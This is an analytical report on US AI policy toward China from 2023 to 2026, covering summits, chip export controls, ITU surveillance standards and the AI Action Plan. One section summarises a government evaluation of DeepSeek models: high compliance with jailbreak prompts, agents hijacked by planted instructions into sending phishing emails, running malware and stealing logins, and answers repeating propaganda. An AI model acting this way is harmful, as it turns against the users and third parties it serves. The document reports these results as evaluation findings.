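# The Trump administration and AI partnership with authoritarian states, 2025–2026

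## US contact with China on AI before February 2025

In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that countries chain themselves to authoritarian regimes by partnering with them on technology, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies as an aim. In 2026 the administration opened talks with China on the risks of advanced AI.

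"Partnership" can refer to at least three activities, and a government can refuse one while pursuing another. Whether those positions contradict one another therefore depends largely on which meaning is used.

**Technology partnership** means buying, hosting or jointly building AI systems, chips or networks with another country's firms or government. In one familiar case, the UK let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, into its 5G mobile networks and then decided to remove it over several years. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports a quarrel in which that decision came up again.

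**Institutional cooperation** means writing AI standards, principles or declarations together, in international bodies or at summits. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US ambassador had worked for months to win Beijing's support. That July, China led a resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Bloomberg (2024) called the July resolution non-binding and largely symbolic.

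**Risk dialogue** means government talks on the dangers of AI, such as accidents, misuse and military use, without sharing technology. Before the first such talks between the US and China, in Geneva in May 2024, a US official told reporters that the meeting would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research. The official also said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

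These categories overlap somewhat. The best-known document of the period, for example, is a summit declaration about AI risk, which is institutional cooperation in form but close to risk dialogue in content.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, joined the European Union in backing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because their makers fail to control them. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an international research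 network, and meet again in 2024.

They agreed to no limits on what a country may build, and to no inspections or penalties. Each government would write its own policies, which the declaration twice allows to vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) classes the declaration as a political commitment, which seems right.

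China also had no part in the summit's most practical agreement. On the second day, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models before their release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and a set of American, British and French AI companies. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described the governments involved as "like-minded". China did join a more modest project, in which every country at the summit undertook to nominate experts to a panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that would report on the state of the science.

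The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments discussed AI safety with a Chinese delegation that included officials from the foreign and science ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which censors online content in China.

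The two sides explained to each other how they approached AI risk. They made no decisions and issued no joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted. US officials had told reporters beforehand to expect neither a statement nor other "deliverables", according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the American side had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry, in a translation by Geopolitechs, wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and reported taking "a stern stance" against American restrictions. In public, the two sides agreed that AI brings risks as well as opportunities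 and that the talks had been worthwhile.

The one specific commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Before the Geneva talks, the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject.

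Biden and Xi's affirmation covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the readout neither defines human control nor provides a way to verify it. For example, an AI system could analyze satellite data and warn a commander of incoming missiles. The affirmation would permit this because the commander would still make the decision, even with only four minutes and no independent way to check the warning. The leaders also said that both countries should develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", but that wording commits neither country to much.

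### Chip controls over the same period

None of this contact loosened American restrictions on technology. In the same conversation in Lima, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology to undermine US security.

The main instrument was export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by Congress's auditors at GAO, the Commerce Department sets technical thresholds for AI chips, and a chip that exceeds them needs a licence. Applications to export to China face a "presumption of denial", meaning the department refuses them unless the exporter can justify the sale. To prevent workarounds, other rules require a licence for goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer and cover chips that foreign factories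 make with American technology. Companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that the US government considers a security or foreign policy concern, face further licence requirements.

Donald Trump's first administration had mostly restricted exports to individual Chinese companies, most famously Huawei. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration began restricting whole classes of technology for all of China. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley summit. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had been making versions for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Commerce Department therefore added a second threshold based on computing performance relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies'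 overseas subsidiaries. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the department restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on and added 140 entities to its Entity List. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries.

The controls left a good deal of trade open. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese buyers could still get older chips, open-source technology and some advanced chips under license. The Biden administration called this approach "small yard, high fence".

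The Commerce Department gave military use as its main reason for the controls, but it mentioned repression every time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which announced the first rules, quoted a senior official accusing Beijing of using supercomputers to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens". The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) mentioned facial recognition, and its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) mentioned the surveillance of minorities and dissidents. On the eve of the Paris summit, Biden's policy was to refuse technology partnership with China in the most advanced chips while accepting institutional cooperation and risk dialogue.

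### The dispute over inviting China

Opponents of this kind of contact made their fullest public case in Britain, in the weeks before the Bletchley summit, and largely within the governing Conservative Party. They argued that treating China as a partner on AI safety lends respectability to its surveillance and censorship. This legitimation objection is relevant to any declaration or dialogue that includes Beijing.

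Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit. She said China had used technology "to aid its oppression of millions" and saw AI as "a means of state control", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She added that no reasonable person would expect Beijing to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, and that the concerns that led to Huawei's removal should also have ruled out inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". A month earlier, he had argued that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak", as HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported.

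The letter makes several different complaints. The worry about looking weak concerns Britain's standing, and the worry about broken promises concerns whether a deal is worth having. Only the passage on oppression points towards legitimation, and it leaves the reader to infer that holding talks on technology with a government that uses technology to repress people makes the repression more respectable. The Huawei comparison is the weakest part of the letter. Taking Huawei's equipment out of a phone network removes a foreign supplier from infrastructure that a country relies on, but having a Chinese delegate at a conference doesn't make anyone dependent on China.

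Prime Minister Sunak replied on 26 October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was right even if it was not easy. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had already argued that the government could not protect the British public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading nations in the field. Not all of China's critics sided with Truss. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher line on Beijing, thought the invitation "broadly good news", but warned that China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

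After the summit, Sunak said that both those who had opposed inviting China and those who had said it would never agree to a text were wrong. China's signature refutes the second group, but it does not answer Truss, who had predicted that China would not comply. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". That judgment concerns the strategy and leaves the charge that the invitation conferred legitimacy largely unanswered.

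### Testing the objection and the reply

The charge that talks legitimize Beijing is hard to test, because almost any meeting can count as legitimation. Testing it requires an observable effect, such as governments that meet with Beijing criticizing its abuses less or dropping measures against them. The US record is evidence against that effect. US officials condemned Chinese surveillance in October 2023, signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, complained of Chinese misuse of AI at Geneva, and named the repression of dissidents in new chip rules just after Lima. Britain is a less clear case. Sunak took a softer line on China than Truss, but he had done so since taking office a year before the Bletchley summit, so the softer line was probably more a cause of China's invitation to the summit than a result of it.

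Another possible effect is that Beijing gains standing and uses it to deflect criticism. The objection is stronger here. In its account of the Geneva talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said its approach to AI had always been "people-centred", and within two months China was leading a UN resolution that the United States co-sponsored. China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and hardly needed Bletchley to be heard at the UN, so the added standing was probably small, though not zero.

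The wording of the Bletchley Declaration also gives the critics some support. The declaration mentions human rights and privacy but does not contain the words "surveillance" or "censorship". China, which runs mass surveillance, was therefore able to sign a statement on the dangers of AI that did not mention the practice. This is at least a plausible example of how such agreements could legitimize a government like China's.

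The UN resolution of March 2024 is a better test of whether endorsing an international text changes what a government does at home, because its text does touch Chinese practice. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors. China co-sponsored the resolution, which calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Two months later, Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, still described China's digital surveillance system, which includes AI, as one of the most intrusive in the world. The Commerce Department was still citing repression in December. Neither account measures conduct before and after the resolution, and the department was justifying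 its own rules. But these accounts give no sign that co-sponsoring the resolution altered Chinese conduct, and there was little reason to expect that it would, since General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

In ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a joint statement by civil society groups, the signatories "strongly commend" the clause on refraining and ceasing. Campaigners can now hold Beijing to a standard it endorsed, a modest gain that excluding China would have prevented.

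Truss's pessimism about conduct inside China was justified, but it does not refute Sunak's argument, because Sunak never claimed that an invitation would reform the Chinese state. Sunak's argument was about dangers that cross borders, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, and whether Chinese developers and officials would recognise the risk and act on it. The evidence that they would is limited to a shared scientific panel, one day of talks and one sentence on nuclear weapons. But these took little effort to obtain, and none of them improved Chinese police surveillance. Selling advanced chips could improve it, so concern about surveillance is a stronger objection to technology partnership than to a declaration or a day of talks.

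## Vance's Paris speech and the unsigned declaration, February 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for it. The same month, DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a free reasoning model that seemed to match American systems at a much lower cost. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, linked the release to a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price.

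France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special representative, and French President Emmanuel Macron said he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China. On the first evening, Vance walked out of Macron's dinner for the leaders. According to Worldcrunch, he left just before Zhang got up to speak, but Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner* cites a French journalist in the room who said Vance left as Zhang began praising trade and the UN.

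### The passage on authoritarian regimes

Vance spoke the next day for about fifteen minutes. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he announces four points:

- The United States would keep its AI the world's "gold standard" and be the "partner of choice" for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
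- The administration would favour workers and use AI to create jobs.

Much of the speech was a complaint about regulation, especially Europe's. The passage on authoritarian regimes belongs to the point about bias and censorship and lasts less than two minutes. Put in logical order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hostile governments have used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. Some have stolen AI and used it to strengthen military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and produce propaganda.
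2. The United States will block this. It will protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to "close pathways" by which adversaries could obtain dangerous capabilities.
3. Other countries already know what dependence costs. Authoritarian governments subsidise CCTV cameras and 5G equipment and export them cheaply, and the buyer ends up chained to a "master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure.
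4. Partnering with such regimes therefore "never pays off in the long-term", and a country should be suspicious of any deal that looks too good to be true.

The speech contains two policies. The promise to protect chips concerns US exports, and the warning about partners concerns the technology other countries allow in. Vance addressed the warning to "our international friends", meaning governments that were choosing suppliers. He never named China, but his mention of 5G left little doubt that he meant it.

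Vance rejected technology partnerships with authoritarian suppliers but did not address whether governments should talk to Beijing about accidents, misuse or military AI. He opened by saying he had not come to discuss AI safety, and came closest to the subject near the end, when he allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". He was worried that partnerships would create dependence, and did not repeat the objection British Conservatives had raised before the Bletchley summit, that engaging Beijing would give it legitimacy.

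In Paris, Vance warned that countries buying technology from authoritarian governments could become dependent on them, but his warning did not cover selling to such governments. Three months later, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and backed a huge data-centre campus there, to run on American chips. This was consistent with the speech, though critics may find it unprincipled.

### Huawei and the evidence for dependence

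The 5G example comes from Trump's first term. A company that builds a mobile network keeps updating and repairing it for years, so the buyer has to trust the supplier long after the sale. American officials argued that nobody could trust Huawei in that role, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. They pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, warned that Washington might share less intelligence with those that refused, and in May 2019 put the company on the Entity List.

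Britain at first resisted pressure to ban Huawei. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed the company into the less sensitive parts of the 5G network, with a cap of 35%. In May Washington moved to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute parts, and in July the government told operators to remove all of the company's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. Ministers put the cost at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years.

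This supports Vance on the cost of dependence. The equipment was cheap to buy but very expensive for Britain to remove. Replacing Chinese equipment has been expensive in the United States too, where Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to help carriers, most of them small. But Britain had to act because of an American export rule, not because Beijing had switched anything off.

The public evidence for infiltration is thinner. Huawei ran a centre in Britain that inspected its code under government oversight. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects, which British security officials did not attribute to the Chinese state. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei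 could secretly enter networks through access points meant for police wiretaps, but they published no proof, and Huawei denied the claim.

In a campaign that came to light in 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into at least nine American telecoms companies without China having to sell them equipment first. Beijing clearly wants to get into foreign networks, but it's less clear how much easier Chinese equipment makes this. Caution still seems reasonable for early adopters and later buyers alike, because back doors are hard to find and networks take years to replace, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act.

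The 5G comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, which is close to the situation Vance described. But anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek then receives no data and cannot turn the model off, though users might still worry about hidden flaws or answers that follow Chinese censorship. Vance ended the passage with a Silicon Valley adage, "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", which applies much better to the app than to the downloaded model.

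### Dependence on American suppliers

Much of this reasoning also applies to buying from the United States. In the same speech, Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would run on American chips, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. A government that runs its public services on those companies' systems would find that refusal harder to ignore.

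Washington has used this leverage on friendly countries. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, complained that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier". Trump dropped the rule, but that gives buyers little reassurance, because their access can change with each president.

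Infiltration also has an American precedent. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can require cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad.

The best reply is that it matters whom the supplier answers to. American companies can fight their government in open court, as Microsoft did for years over emails stored in Ireland, and Chinese companies can't realistically do the same. This probably makes American equipment the smaller spying risk for an American ally. It does much less to reduce the risk of losing access, because export licences depend on current US policy.

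Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that American companies could build AI infrastructure with little "backdoor risk" and no lock-in: "They build it; it's yours." This was a sales pitch, and a country that owns its data centre still needs permission to buy the next generation of chips. Because most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recommends that governments map their dependencies and spread them across several suppliers. On that view, replacing a Chinese monopoly with an American one solves only part of the problem.

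A Financial Times report, reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, described Europe as trying to rely less on both the United States and China, with about €200 billion of planned investment announced at the summit. In their speeches, however, European leaders mostly answered Vance on regulation. Macron said "we need these rules for AI to move forward", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, although he also wanted to cut red tape. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen.

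The next day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes and subsidised exports. Guo answered that China favours open-source AI, has helped developing countries build capacity, and opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). His point about open source has some force, for the reason given above, but he did not address the charge of surveillance.

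### What the declaration said and who signed it

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is short and non-binding. A draft dated 30 January, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, nearly matches the final text. The statement's priorities include narrowing digital divides, making AI "sustainable for people and the planet", and coordinating international governance. Participants backed a platform for public-interest AI and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to two planned UN initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

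People worried about AI risks disliked the declaration because it said so little about those risks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, including China, India, France and Germany. Other counts differ slightly, perhaps because, as the Deccan Herald reported, the French presidency left the text open for late signatures. Guo presented China's signature as proof of its positive attitude to AI governance and said the document "spoke highly" of China's work on its 2024 UN resolution, but the leaked draft only lists General Assembly resolutions alongside the work of bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the G20. Beijing evidently wanted some prestige from the text, as the legitimation objection would predict.

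The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation to a member of the House of Lords five months later, and added that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

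Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but the philosopher John Tasioulas, writing in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The government's stated reason is at least plausible, since the text says very little about security. None of the explanations involved China's signature.

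### Why the United States refused

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. The two main possible explanations are that the administration objected to the text's content or that it did not want to sign alongside China.

The walkout at dinner and the warning in the speech are the best evidence for the second reading. But leaving the room when a Chinese official speaks is an easy gesture, and the warning was about suppliers. No report of the negotiations mentions the Americans objecting to China as a signatory.

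The reports describe a dispute over wording. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times story that Washington had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. CSIS lists multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment as the reported objections. An official from a signatory country who was present at the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. These accounts are second-hand or anonymous and don't match exactly, but they all concern the text's content. They also fit the draft, which refers repeatedly to sustainability and the UN. The draft doesn't mention existential risk, so the Americans had nothing to object to on that point.

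The timing also suggests that the US refusal was not a response to China signing. The week before the summit, Transformer predicted that the Trump administration would probably not sign because of the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. That prediction did not depend on whether China would sign, and some observers were surprised when China did.

Better evidence comes from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where the same administration endorsed a non-binding declaration that China also endorsed (Fortune, 2026). That text was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and Brookings noted its references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The endorsement shows that the administration had no standing rule against signing a text with China, but it does not settle what Vance's delegation was thinking in Paris, because relations with Beijing could have changed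 in the meantime.

Kratsios's speech at the same summit further supports the first reading. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", criticised the UN's Global Dialogue by name, and said "we totally reject global governance of AI". The Paris declaration had endorsed that dialogue and included sustainability and inclusion in its title. Kratsios spoke a year after the US refused to sign, but his speech is the closest thing to an official explanation of the refusal.

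I would not separate the two readings completely, because China wants the UN to lead on AI governance. An administration that distrusts both China and the UN could dislike the UN passages for both reasons. Even so, it would be objecting to giving more authority to a forum that Beijing favours, and it could still sign other texts beside China.

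## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the contest over international bodies

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Two of its three pillars concern innovation and infrastructure at home. The third, on diplomacy and security, includes a programme to export American AI to allies and partners and an instruction to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

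### The third pillar

The administration wants to sell the whole AI "technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) as a package. Under the plan, the Commerce Department collects proposals from groups of companies and selects some. Other agencies, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, help to close deals with foreign buyers that meet American security requirements. The stated reason, which echoes Vance's warning in Paris, is that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

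The offer is open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and buyers do not have to be democracies. The third pillar uses the phrases "like-minded nations" and "shared values" in its passage on governance bodies, not in this offer.

The AI Action Plan names the United Nations and its telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), along with the OECD, the G7, the G20, and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The White House complains that too many of their efforts on AI call for burdensome regulation, push cultural agendas through vague "codes of conduct", or are influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

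Only the last complaint is about China, even though the heading mentions no other. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7, and the G7 wrote an AI code of conduct in 2023. The administration therefore had two separate objections to institutional cooperation. It objected to the rules these bodies were writing, and would have done so even without China's involvement, and it objected to Beijing's part in writing them.

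The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The instruction does not call for leaving these bodies or excluding China, and it has no budget, deadline or measure of success. It also fit poorly with other policy. The day before the plan's release, the State Department had announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, which adopted a global recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and still includes China as a member.

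### How Chinese firms proposed facial-recognition standards

A technical standard is a shared specification, such as the way a camera sends video over a network. At the ITU, companies can turn their preferences into a standard roughly as follows:

1. A member government or company submits a proposal to a study group, which is a committee of specialists.
2. If the group accepts the proposal, it opens a work item and appoints editors, who revise the draft over several meetings.
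3. The group approves the text. Technical drafts can take a fast route with a short comment period. For drafts with implications for policy or regulation, the ITU formally consults governments, which takes longer.
4. The ITU publishes the result as a "Recommendation". Nobody has to follow it, but governments can write it into their purchasing rules, and a company whose products already match it then has a head start.

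China puts a lot of effort into this process. It is known for sending the largest delegation to the study groups, and Huawei has reportedly submitted about 2,000 proposals, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.

The case behind the White House's complaint became public in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. The standards would allow different companies' surveillance equipment to work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019).

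South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported that the draft on facial recognition required systems to store people's facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Suggested uses included police checks on people in public spaces and comparing a "fugitive library" with a library of the local population. Human rights lawyers objected, with some justification, that this was policy. An ordinary specification might cover how to encode an image of a face, but this one also covered what to record about people and what the police could do with it.

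Commercial interest was also visible. The study group had already accepted a smart street light proposal from ZTE and China Mobile in June 2019, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). A person working closely with the ITU said that ZTE's street light closely matched the standard. In the same coverage, summarised in Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 said that ITU standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights or data protection.

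The facial-recognition draft never became a standard. The work item that matches it is ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). In March 2020, three months after the leak, the study group moved it to the slower approval route, and in April 2021 the group agreed to stop work on it. The ITU's record does not include a reason, though the timing suggests that publicity helped stop it.

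The best-known example had failed four years before the White House complained about it, but less prominent surveillance standards passed. In December 2022 the ITU approved *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2021), which covers sending high-quality surveillance video over 5G. All five listed supporters were Chinese, and two of them, Huawei and Dahua, were on the US Entity List.

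In October 2025, three months after the plan came out, a study group agreed on *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025), whose listed uses include public security. According to the ITU's work record, two of its editors had also edited the abandoned facial-recognition draft. The standard looks milder than the 2019 draft, although a system that recognises vehicles can also track their drivers. Work on it began in 2018, so it would be unfair to treat its progress as a failure of the plan. But the White House was right that Chinese companies were still working in this area.

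*Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argued that people exaggerate the danger of such standards. ITU standards are voluntary, and companies have little reason to build to one that the United States and Britain reject. ITIF also found that China often struggled to win support. In 2019 Huawei proposed a more centralised redesign of the internet called "New IP", and the United States and European governments defeated it once they noticed it.

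This argument works for countries that can write their own rules, but others may adopt the ITU's text unchanged. Richard Wingfield, then of the internet rights group Global Partners Digital, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves. Many of these countries also buy Chinese surveillance equipment, and a voluntary standard can become the specification in their government tenders.

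### China's plan, three days later

On 26 July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* contrasts Beijing's preference for a consensus-based framework anchored in the UN with Washington's for an alliance built around American infrastructure and technology. The Chinese plan also called for narrowing the digital divide and for global coordination on testing AI for risks and responding to incidents.

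Each government had picked the setting that suits it. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it does well when countries choose among suppliers. China has good relations with many developing countries, which form a majority in the General Assembly. Beijing also insisted on "respect for national sovereignty" in its plan, which would let a government censor and monitor its population without outside interference. That is a weakness in China's offer, but a poor country seeking training and computing power may not care much about it.

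### Testing DeepSeek for party talking points

The AI Action Plan also proposed testing Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* reported. The plan assigned the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

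To test for political bias, CAISI asked the models a set of sensitive questions and counted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models gave four times as many of these as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported the rates for V3.1 on one dataset as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese. The ratio sounds more alarming than the rates, since even in Chinese about seven in eight answers did not follow the party's line. The finding still matters, even to buyers who run the model on their own machines, because the slant is in the model itself.

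The security results were worse for DeepSeek:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking (using a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| Agent hijacking (planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads) | Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey than US frontier models |
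| Cost | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. For a company choosing a model, hijacking is probably a bigger concern than propaganda. But weak safety training may explain why a model is easy to hijack, and CAISI's headline findings do not include a back door planted by Beijing.

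The evaluation has other limits. CAISI belongs to the department responsible for selling American AI abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by announcing that "American AI dominates". The results may still be right, but this is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests. CAISI also searched for only one government's narratives, so the results cannot show whether American models favour Washington's. Every model in the comparison is now out of date, though CAISI has since tested newer Chinese systems, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for which NIST published a "CCP alignment score".

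### The UN, New Delhi and Doha

The United States took a harder line at the UN in the year after the plan. In August 2025 it let the General Assembly set up, without a vote, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the Paris declaration had endorsed. The following month Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

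The same month, Kratsios warned in New Delhi against making AI "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported. Endorsing the summit's declaration was consistent with his warning, because the declaration created no institution that could study, review or criticise US actions, as the UN panel might.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump himself rejected international regulation of AI. He also announced that the US government would call the technology "super intelligence" from then on and hoped that the world would follow, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He was open to some international work on AI, however. Addressing the Assembly a year earlier, he had proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

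The clearest test of the instruction to compete inside standards bodies came in November 2026, at the conference the ITU holds every four years, this time in Doha. The United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214, the basis for the ITU's work on AI. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* (2026), the US amendment would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and barred ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States had helped propose the resolution in 2022, with Canada and European governments. China submitted a more modest amendment jointly with India and Vietnam.

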